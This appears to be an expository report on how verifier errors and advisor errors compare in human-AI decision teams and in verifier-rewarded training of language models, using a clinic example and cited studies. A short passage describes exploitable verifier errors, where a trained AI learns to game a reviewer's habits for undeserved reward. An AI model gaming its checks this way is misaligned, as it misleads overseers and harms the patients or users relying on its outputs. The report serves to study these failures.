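# Errors in the Verifier versus Errors in the Advisor in Human-AI Decision Teams

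## Advisors, verifiers and the ways each can be wrong

A human-AI decision team is a group of people and AI systems that share the work of making decisions, such as a doctor with a diagnostic program or a programmer with a coding assistant. In most such teams, one member (the advisor) proposes answers and another (the verifier) checks them. A wrong proposal may mislead whoever decides. A wrong check may let a bad proposal through or reject a good one, and anyone who learns from it learns the wrong lesson. Hospitals, software firms and AI developers have limited money for oversight, so they need to know which error costs them more and which is cheaper to reduce.

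For example, a patient at a clinic complains of tiredness. An AI system reads the notes and suggests iron deficiency. The clinician considers the suggestion and either treats the patient for iron deficiency or looks for another cause. A week later, a senior physician, who now has the blood results, reviews the file and marks the diagnosis right or wrong.

In this example, the AI system is the *advisor*, the team member that proposes an answer or action before the decision. An advisor can also be human. The clinician is the *decider*, who makes the final decision and may accept or override the advice. The senior physician is the *verifier*, who judges whether a proposal or an outcome is right. A program or a laboratory test can also be a verifier. The verifier's output is the *evaluation signal*, which is a mark on a file here but can be a label, a reward, or a pass or fail in other cases.

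### People and machines in each role

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the most familiar arrangement, in which the AI recommends and the person decides. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, reversed the order. Its clinicians make the diagnosis, and a tool called AI Consult then looks for mistakes. According to OpenAI, clinicians may ignore a yellow alert but must view a red one before continuing, and the final decision remains theirs. The AI is therefore the verifier, and the clinician both proposes and decides.

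Other teams put a person back in the checking role. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Mahdavi, Guu and Barral, 2025) proposes a design in which an AI system interviews the patient and passes its assessment to a primary care physician, who oversees the system and remains accountable. A machine can also be the decider. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys robots and programs that choose their own actions while a person suggests what to do next. And a verifier can have its own advisor. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and some had an AI assistant for the task.

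The person who receives an AI's advice is often also its verifier. A clinician who wonders whether to believe the AI's suggestion is already verifying it, before any senior physician sees the file. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat such oversight as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to measure how well an observer tells signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice. They define the hit rate as the share of right advice a person follows and the false-alarm rate as the share of wrong advice the person follows. From these they compute how well the person tells good advice from bad and, separately, how inclined the person is to accept or reject advice in general. A clinician who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate without checking anything. In the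 ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they did screen the advice, though weakly. Some of the harm that experimenters attribute to bad advice therefore comes from bad checking.

Psychologists had a standard way of studying advice long before AI systems gave any. In the judge-advisor system, a participant makes a first judgment, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) carries the set-up over to AI: participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction and its explanation, and predicted again. Because the first answer is on record, the experimenter can see how far the advice moved it. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

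weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who puts the chance of iron deficiency at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. For yes-or-no decisions, experimenters count how often people accept wrong advice (*overreliance*) and how often they reject right advice (*underreliance*). The set-up's name can be confusing because its "judge" is the person who makes the decision. The basic version has no separate verifier, since the experimenter already knows the right answer and may or may not reveal it.

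### One decision or many

The senior physician's mark can serve two purposes. If she reads the file before treatment begins, the mark is a gate on a single decision, and a mistake affects only that patient. If she reads it afterwards, the mark comes too late for that patient but can serve as a signal for many later decisions. The clinician may learn from it which suggestions to trust, and the developer may train the next version of the AI on it, so a mistake can affect patients whose files she never opens. The same verifier may do both jobs. Jain and colleagues list training, evaluation and monitoring as uses for one oversight signal.

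People learn from *outcome feedback*, which means being told the right answer after they decide. Bansal and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a case arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and the environment returns a reward that depends on the person's choice, the best choice and costs such as time. Over many rounds the person learns where the AI fails. Experimenters can also limit the feedback. In a study of rearrest predictions reanalysed by Berger and colleagues, participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and saw an algorithm's predictions for the rest.

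The machine counterpart is *reinforcement learning* (RL), training by trial in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) applies it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, using rewards from an automatic checker. The checker may be an answer key or a set of unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25, each passing answer scores about +1.7 and each failing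 one about −0.6, and training makes the passing answers more likely. If all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm relies on the checker alone to tell whether an answer is right, so a wrong answer that passes gains as much as a right one.

This literature does not always separate advice from checking. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones, but they note that some researchers call a teacher's "correct" or "wrong" advice. Under the roles described above, a teacher who comments after an action is a verifier.

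### How a check goes wrong

Suppose the AI suggests diagnoses for 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. The senior physician reviews every suggestion, with these results:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 720 | 60 (false acceptances) | 780 |
| Reviewer rejects | 80 (false rejections) | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The advisor has one error rate, 20%, while the verifier has two. She rejects 80 of the 800 right suggestions, a *false rejection* rate of 10%, and accepts 60 of the 200 wrong ones, a *false acceptance* rate of 30%. Papers on RLVR call these errors false negatives and false positives.

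*Youden's index*, or J, combines the two. It is the share of right items accepted minus the share of wrong items accepted, which for this reviewer is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Youden proposed it in 1950 as a measure of diagnostic tests, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the verifiers in RLVR. A verifier with a J of 1 is perfect, and one with a J of 0 is no better than chance. Below 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that users can correct such a test by swapping its labels, though they first have to notice that J is negative.

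The table does not show which files the reviewer gets wrong, and this matters a great deal to anyone who learns from her marks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a *random error* as one that depends only on whether the answer is right. A reviewer who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes random errors. A *systematic error* depends on other features of the case or the answer. For example, ferritin, the usual blood marker of iron stores, rises during inflammation, so a reviewer who relies on it will tend to reject correct diagnoses of iron deficiency in patients who also have an infection. A program that marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2" also makes a systematic error. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change as the learner's answers come to trigger the error more or less often.

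An *exploitable error* is a systematic false acceptance that a learner can find and reproduce to gain undeserved reward. Suppose the reviewer tends to pass any file that quotes a clinical guideline. An AI system trained on her marks may learn to quote guidelines in every file, whatever the diagnosis. Her false acceptance rate would then rise even though her habits had not changed. Gupta and Joshi add that the learner must produce the feature that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it.

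Advisors also err randomly or systematically, but a pattern in an advisor's errors can help the team. A clinician with accurate outcome feedback can learn to override an AI that fails on elderly patients, but can't tell when to doubt one that fails at random. Bansal and colleagues found that people more easily learned an AI's weaknesses when its failures followed a simple, regular rule. This learning depends on the verifier's feedback, however, so a clinician with a bad verifier may never discover that the advisor is bad.

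### Why equal error rates do not make a fair comparison

Equal error rates for the advisor and the verifier, say 10% each, are not directly comparable because they are percentages of different things. An advisor's error rate covers all cases, a verifier's false acceptance rate covers only wrong proposals, and a false rejection rate covers only right ones. In the clinic above, raising the advisor's error rate by ten percentage points produces 100 more wrong suggestions, of which the reviewer catches 70 and approves 30. Raising her false acceptance rate by ten points instead leads her to approve 20 more wrong suggestions, and raising her false rejection rate by ten points leads her to send back 80 more correct ones. The harm from those rejections depends on what follows, which may be a second look that takes a few minutes or months of suffering for a patient who goes without treatment.

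Two verifiers with the same J can make very different errors. A test that accepts 90% of right items and 30% of wrong ones has the same J as a test that accepts 70% and 10%. If the clinic, with its 800 right suggestions and 200 wrong ones, replaced its reviewer of the first kind with one of the second, wrong approvals would fall from 60 to 20 and false rejections would rise from 80 to 240. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* explains that J implicitly weights the two errors according to how common each kind of case is. At the clinic, a single false acceptance lowers J by 1/200 and a single false rejection lowers it by 1/800, so J treats the false acceptance as four times as serious. If the AI improves to 950 right suggestions out of 1,000, the ratio becomes 19 to 1, although a misdiagnosis harms the patient no more than before. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain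 in certainty* says more simply that J suits tests whose two errors are about equally serious. By the arithmetic above, that is strictly true only when right and wrong suggestions are equally common.

The pattern of an advisor's or verifier's errors can matter more than their rate. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has used a 95% accurate system for a year and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that errs on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about elderly patients, for whom she trusts the system most. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with a very low initial false acceptance rate can still ruin a training run, while one with a strictly higher error rate does less damage.

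### Yardsticks and sources of evidence

For single decisions, a workable measure is how much accuracy the team loses when one member's error rate rises by a percentage point and everything else stays fixed. Researchers also often ask whether a human-AI team achieves *complementarity*, meaning that it does better than either its human or its AI would alone.

Assessing learning requires two more measures, the time taken to reach a given standard and the final performance. Rad and colleagues distinguish "rate" from "fate", since noise in the rewards may only slow learning or may change where it ends. Egashira and colleagues sort the results of training into delay (the usual final level, reached late), plateau (a lower final level) and collapse (performance that falls). They could distinguish these results because they trained models on sums with known answers and recorded the true reward alongside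 the verifier's. Without known answers, researchers can see only the verifier's reward, which also rises when a model exploits one of the verifier's errors.

The last yardstick is the money, staff time or computing needed to bring an error rate down, including what is needed to find the errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer observes during training is in general insufficient to detect wrongly accepted answers, so finding them requires audits that establish correctness independently.

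The evidence comes from three research traditions that rarely measure the same thing. Studies of noisy labels, a branch of machine learning that now includes RLVR, train models on wrong labels or rewards and then measure their accuracy, usually with no human making decisions. Work on advice in reinforcement learning has largely treated human input as a way to speed up training. Human-AI experiments measure people's accuracy and their reliance on advice, often within a single session, so they can show little about how people learn. Research on advice among people is also divided. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, examined 143 studies and found one stream of laboratory experiments and another of field observations in organisations. Even within RLVR, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and general form of effects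 across studies, because the models, training set-ups and reference standards differ too much to compare effect sizes.

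## A single decision: the arithmetic of bad advice and bad checking

For a single decision, probability theory lets us compare the advisor's errors and the verifier's errors on one scale. In this hypothetical example, the clinic's senior physician accepts 90% of the AI's right suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones. She reads every file, and no treatment begins without her approval. The AI is weaker than before and suggests the right diagnosis for only 70% of patients. The figures in the other worked examples are also hypothetical, and the calculations are original. Measured results appear with the name of their study.

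### The gate formula

Out of 1,000 suggestions, 700 are right, and the physician accepts 630 of them. She also accepts 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 720 suggestions that pass, 87.5% are therefore right. The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of right cases to wrong ones:

odds that an accepted proposal is right = odds that a proposal is right × (share of right proposals accepted / share of wrong proposals accepted)

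The AI's odds are 7 to 3, the physician accepts right suggestions three times as readily as wrong ones, and the product is 7 to 1. This is Bayes' rule. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use it in its probability form. If p is the share of proposals that are right, T the share of right ones accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, then

share of accepted proposals that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

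On the odds scale, better advice and better checking are interchangeable. Doubling the odds of a right proposal does exactly as much as halving the share of wrong proposals that pass. Percentage points do not trade one for one, however, and the formula ignores the right answers that the gate throws away. Three possible changes at the clinic show both effects:

| Per 1,000 suggestions | Right among accepted | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Wrong rejected |
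|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 87.5% | 630 | 90 | 70 | 210 |
| AI right 80% of the time | 92.3% | 720 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Physician accepts 20% of wrong suggestions | 91.3% | 630 | 60 | 70 | 240 |
| Physician accepts 10% of wrong and 70% of right ones | 94.2% | 490 | 30 | 210 | 270 |

Sixty errors get through with either the better AI or the more careful physician. But with the better AI, 90 more patients get the right treatment straight away, and 220 cases are left to sort out instead of 310. The better AI also means that 92.3% of accepted suggestions are correct. To match that, the physician would have to cut her acceptance of wrong suggestions to 17.5%.

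In the last row, the accepted suggestions are the most accurate, but the physician also rejects the most correct suggestions. If rejecting a file does no harm, and accepting a wrong treatment does k times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the stricter physician does better than the original one only when k is above 2.3.

Her J is 0.6 in both cases, but J alone does not determine how much checking helps. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, consider the case where nothing limits how far the selected answers may depart from the generator's usual output. They prove that the shortfall from perfect accuracy then shrinks linearly with J, at a rate that depends on how much the verifier accepts. Rearranged, their result gives the accuracy gain from checking as p(1 − p)J divided by the share of proposals accepted. The original physician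 accepts 72% of files and adds 17.5 percentage points, while the stricter one accepts 52% and adds 24.2.

Rejecting correct answers does the most harm when there is no second attempt. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed an AI agent's attempts to fix real software faults. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model screened the attempts and discarded those it rated as more likely wrong than right, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some good fixes were discarded and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was to use no screen with one attempt, a lenient screen with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

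The formula also treats the advisor and the verifier as separate, though a change in one can alter the other. Iyengar compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks whose original unit tests miss some faults. The share of wrong programs that passed those tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. A better advisor makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. If the clinic's move from 70% to 80% accuracy also raised the physician's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 30% to 40%, accuracy among accepted suggestions would reach 90%, not 92.3%. If that acceptance rate rose to 51%, there would be no gain.

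Part of this problem is calibration when verifiers give a score instead of a pass or fail. Under a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. When Iyengar reset the pass marks so that each model passed 90% of each generator's right answers, only 9 of the 19 did.

### When the decider can override the advice

The gate formula leaves open what happens after a rejection. In a task with two options, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a decider who rejects the advice picks the other option. Overriding wrong advice then always gives the right answer, and overriding right advice always gives the wrong one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, x the rate at which the decider accepts right advice, and y the rate at which the decider overrides wrong advice. Adding the two ways in which the team can be right gives

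team accuracy = a·x + (1 − a)·y

This derivation is original and uses nothing beyond the definitions. Suppose the AI reads 80% of X-rays correctly and a doctor accepts 90% of its right readings and overrides 60% of its wrong ones. The team is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time. Now let each of the three rates fall by ten points in turn:

- If the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the team falls to 81%.
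- If the doctor accepts only 80% of right readings, the team falls to 76%.
- If she overrides only 50% of wrong readings, the team falls to 82%.

In general, team accuracy falls by x − y points for each point of AI accuracy lost, by a points for each point off x, and by 1 − a points for each point off y. So as the AI improves, a given rise in the doctor's false rejection rate lowers team accuracy more, and a given rise in her false acceptance rate lowers it less.

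The difference x − y measures how much the team's accuracy depends on the AI's. A doctor who ignores the AI and reads 75% of X-rays correctly by herself will agree with 75% of its right readings and disagree with 75% of its wrong ones. Her x and y are equal, so the AI's accuracy makes no difference to the team's. A doctor who accepts everything has x = 1 and y = 0, so the team's accuracy falls by as much as the AI's does. The decider's skill at telling right advice from wrong is a separate quantity, x + y − 1, which is her own J. It is 0.5 for the doctor who ignores the AI and 0 for the one who accepts everything.

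By the same formula, the team beats the AI alone when y/(1 − x) exceeds a/(1 − a), the AI's odds of being right. For the doctor in the example, the left side is 0.6/0.1 = 6. With an 80% accurate AI, whose odds are 4, she raises accuracy by four percentage points. With a 90% accurate AI, whose odds are 9, the team scores 87% and would do better if she accepted every reading. She checks equally well in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right readings to wrongly override. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 86%.

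With more than two options, a decider who overrides wrong advice must still find the right answer. If she finds it half the time, the second term halves and the team's accuracy in the example drops from 84% to 78%, below that of the AI alone. x and y may also change when the AI changes, and only experiments with people can measure them.

### Trying again until something passes

A machine advisor can try again at little cost. If a coding assistant's program fails its tests, the assistant can write another, and the loop stops when one passes. Here the symmetry between advice and checking breaks down. Iyengar gives an exact formula for N tries at one problem, assuming that the tries are independent and that the loop fails if nothing passes:

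chance of ending with a right answer = (share of accepted proposals that are right) × (1 − (share of proposals rejected)^N)

Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time, and a gate accepts 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones. The team succeeds 63% of the time with one try, 80.6% with up to two and 85.6% with up to three. More tries bring the success rate closer to a limit of 87.5%, which is the probability the gate formula gives that an accepted proposal is right. With a perfect verifier, up to three tries would succeed 97.3% of the time.

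More tries can therefore make up for rejections but not for false acceptances. A gate that accepted half as many proposals of each kind, 45% of right ones and 15% of wrong ones, would have the same limit of 87.5% but would need 2.8 tries on average instead of 1.4. If the verifier never accepts anything wrong, as with a program that checks formal proofs, false rejections only increase the number of tries. Otherwise they also lower the limit. For the original gate, accepting 80% of right proposals instead of 90% would lower the limit to 86.2%, while accepting 40% of wrong ones instead of 30% would lower it to 84%. A better advisor would raise the limit, but extra tries by the same advisor would not.

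The limit is lowest for hard problems, because it depends on how often the advisor solves the particular problem. If only 10% of proposals for a problem are right, the same gate multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by three, and just 25% of accepted answers are right. An average across problems can hide this. Suppose the advisor is right 90% of the time on three quarters of problems and 10% of the time on the rest, which again makes 70% overall. With a single try, the gate delivers right answers to 63% of problems and wrong ones to 9%, and leaves the rest unanswered. With unlimited tries, it delivers right answers to 78.6% and wrong ones to 21.4%. Most of the unanswered problems were hard ones, and redrawing forces an answer to each of them. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than 1.25 times the benefit of a right one, the extra tries do net harm.

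Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, until one passed the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that GPT-4o's wrong programs pass more easily, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs. In many cases a weak model with unlimited tries still could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, although many researchers at the time hoped that enough tries would let a weak model match a strong one.

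Stroebl and colleagues also scored a right program as 1, no program as 0 and a wrong one as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computing. The tasks were mostly very easy or very hard, and the hard ones were still unsolved after a few tries. With more tries, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

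Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier passed one, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that re-marked solutions found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the hardest group, so a developer who used them to audit the verifier would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

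When Iyengar allowed Llama-3-8B thousands of tries at 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, it produced at least one right answer to 98% of them. A majority vote among the answers picked the right one only about 43% of the time, so most of the errors came from choosing among the answers. But the advisor was also part of the difficulty. Its average success rate on a single try was 27%, which would give 96% success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

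### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers give a score and leave the user to choose a pass mark. Raising the mark lets fewer wrong answers through but also rejects more right ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots this trade-off, with the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers accepted on the vertical. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the pass mark is so high that almost nothing passes, to the top right corner, where it is so low that everything passes. If the verifier is guessing, the curve is the straight diagonal between these corners. J is the height of a point above that diagonal, and the ratio T/F in the gate formula is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point.

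Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, this curve and the generator's own accuracy fully determine how well two common methods work. In *rejection sampling*, the system draws answers until one reaches the pass mark, so its accuracy is the gate formula's at that point of the curve. In *best-of-N*, it draws a fixed number of answers, N, and submits the one with the highest score. With two draws, best-of-N succeeds if both answers are right, or if one is right and outscores the other:

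accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) × (area under the ROC curve)

The area under the curve is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. If p is 70% and the area is 0.8, best-of-2 reaches 82.6%. For larger N, best-of-N fails when a wrong answer outscores all N − 1 others. Averaging the chance of this over every score that the wrong answer might have gives

accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

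where F runs from 0 to 1 and ψ(F) is the chance that a random answer scores below the pass mark at F.

As the budget grows, best-of-N and rejection sampling approach the same limit, which depends only on how steeply the curve rises from the bottom left corner. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Otherwise, the gate formula gives the limit, with the curve's starting slope in place of T/F. For the same average number of draws, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N if the curve never gets steeper from left to right.

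This is also why results at a small budget do not predict the limit. A small budget requires a lenient pass mark, so its results depend on the top right of the curve, while the limit depends on the bottom left. Suppose p is again 70% and two verifiers can both be set to accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. One can become stricter only by rejecting right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so its accuracy stays at 87.5% however many draws it gets. The other, at its strictest, accepts 60% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and reaches 98.6% accuracy. A user who has tried only the lenient setting cannot tell them apart. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, even for well-shaped curves, rejection sampling that is still improving at a given budget may gain nothing more or may go on to reach perfect accuracy.

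They tested the theory with Qwen and Llama models as both generators and verifiers, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH500 (500 harder competition problems). Each verifier reasoned about an answer and scored it from 0 to 10, and they averaged five scores per answer. For a handful of GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 answers per question, estimated the ROC curves and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers, so the match confirms the algebra more than it shows that the theory can predict accuracy on new data.

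On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N results up to three draws and then diverged. The full GSM8K test showed the same pattern. Verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets but differed at larger ones. On both datasets, rejection sampling did better at first, but best-of-N caught up as the budget grew.

The limit may extend to training. Dorner and colleagues show that RL rewarded by the verifier's pass or fail produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling when the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero.

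### Asking for a second opinion

More checks might raise accuracy above the limit that more tries cannot beat. If three physicians with the same error rates as the original one erred independently and decided by majority, they would accept 97% of right suggestions and 22% of wrong ones. This would raise accuracy among accepted suggestions from 87.5% to 91.3%. If all three made the same mistakes on the same cases, the majority would be no more accurate than one physician.

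Repeated checks by AI verifiers fall in between. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations of each answer instead of using one raised the verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came from the early evaluations. Averaging shrinks random error with the square root of the number of evaluations, so 16 independent ones cut it to a quarter, but averaging does not reduce systematic error.

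Iyengar derives that extra votes lower the limit on final accuracy exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. He tested this with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers per question.

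Using different verifiers can help more than repeating the same one. If their errors are independent, each verdict multiplies the odds by its own ratio, as a single gate does. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 AI judges and scoring models on this principle. Weighting the verifiers by accuracy beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points when the researchers could use the right answers to set the weights. Because those answers are usually scarce, their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. But when Iyengar used Weaver's combined scores to pick answers, 86% to 93% were right on MATH-500 and only about 43% on GPQA, where a single vote from one judge did better.

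### Long chains and generators that adapt

Small errors can add up when a verifier judges a solution step by step. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of right steps will reject about a third of flawless 20-step solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar build-up occurs when the verifier steers each step instead of passing or failing it. In the paper's example, a model writes a string of letters and should choose equally between *a* and *b* at each position. If the verifier scores strings ending in *a* too high by a small factor, say 10%, the model picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, the excess of *a*'s is about as large as ordinary chance variation. Over 10,000, it is nearly five times as large, and the mix of strings no longer resembles the intended one. Relative to chance variation, the excess grows with the square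 root of the length. Every string is still valid, so the error distorts the mix of outputs without making any of them incorrect.

In their other example, the verifier's judgment is sound but arrives one step late, so it cannot help with the current choice and the model writes as though it had no verifier. A late judgment can still show that the previous step was bad, so Rohatgi and colleagues let the model erase steps as well as add them. They prove that this backtracking method prevents the errors from growing with length for a broad class of verifier errors. In tests on balanced brackets and on test cases for Python programs, it also came closer to the right mix of outputs than simpler methods did. The method needs extra computing because the model discards some of its work.

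Long searches also raise the risk of accepting a wrong answer. If the advisor cannot solve a problem at all, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 independent tries. An advisor that receives the verifier's scores can raise this chance further, because it can move towards answers the verifier overrates. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose a rule for when to stop such a search. The rule uses past runs in which a slower, more reliable check has marked every proposal right or wrong. In each round of a new run, it compares the verifier's recent scores with those that right and wrong proposals received at the same stage of the past runs. It accepts a proposal only if the evidence is strong enough to allow for all the rounds in which a wrong one could be accepted. The user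 sets the maximum share of accepted proposals that may be wrong.

In a simulation, Hegazy and colleagues made the region the verifier scored highest drift from the right target to a neighbouring one over 50 rounds. With a tolerance of 10%, an average of 8.2% of accepted proposals were wrong. They also tried the rule on protein design, where a fast structure predictor guided 30 rounds of search and a slower one, AlphaFold 3, supplied the reference labels. With a higher tolerance, the search returned more designs, but a larger share were wrong. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the logged ones, so a developer who replaces the generator or the verifier needs a new set of labelled runs.

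## Learning over time: the theory of noisy labels, noisy rewards and bad advice

Calculations for a single decision assume that the advisor, the verifier and the decider don't change, but clinicians and AI systems also learn from the verifier's marks. Theorists have studied how wrong marks affect these learners and, separately, how bad advice affects a learner who receives correct marks. As before, worked examples without a named source are hypothetical, and their calculations are original to this report.

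### Learning from wrong labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, staff search every traveller and label each one a smuggler or not. The official looks for a rule, based on signs such as nervousness, that fits the labels. Sometimes the searchers miss a stash, or find contraband that someone else has hidden in an innocent traveller's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each label has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others, and that η is below one half.

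Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong:

disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

A perfect rule therefore disagrees with a share η of the labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, the perfect rule disagrees with 20% of all labels, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%. The perfect rule still fits best, but the noise shrinks its lead from ten percentage points to six, a factor of 1 − 2η.

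The official needs more examples to detect a smaller lead. Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so if a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the official needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples as with correct labels. This is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%, while at 50% the labels carry no information.

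Angluin and Laird turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the official has N candidate rules, picks the one with the fewest disagreements, and wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that it misjudges no more than a share ε of travellers. This many examples are enough:

2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5,900 examples at η = 20% and 53,000 at η = 40%. An official who knew that every label was right would need 100 examples and could keep any rule that fitted them all. Noise accounts for only part of that difference, because the formula gives 2,100 examples even at η = 0. Laird later found a tighter bound. The official does not need to know η in advance and can estimate it from the lowest disagreement rate among the rules.

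So with random errors, the learner needs more examples but can still end up just as accurate. Errors that depend on the item can both increase the number of examples needed and lower the final accuracy. In a counterexample from Angluin and Laird, there are two kinds of item, and both belong in the category. The first kind makes up 10% of items, and the teacher mislabels 60% of them. The second makes up the other 90%, and the teacher mislabels 48%. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong, but the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that excludes the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%. More examples make the learner more confident in the wrong rule. At the clinic, if the senior physician rejected most correct diagnoses of iron deficiency in patients with infections, an AI trained on her marks could learn that such patients never have it, however well she marked everyone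 else.

Deliberate errors are even harder to tolerate. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of rules, no learner can succeed if an adversary controls a share of the examples at least as large as the error the learner will accept. An official who wants 90% accuracy can cope with 40% random errors, given enough travellers, but not with a smuggler who controls 10% of the examples.

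Even random errors can make a practical learner fail. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels may be computationally infeasible, as Angluin and Laird prove for one very simple family of rules. Most software instead minimises a *loss*, a smoother penalty for wrong predictions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that some such learners can end up close to random guessing, even when every label is equally likely to be wrong. These learners fail even though the labels contain enough information to identify the right rule.

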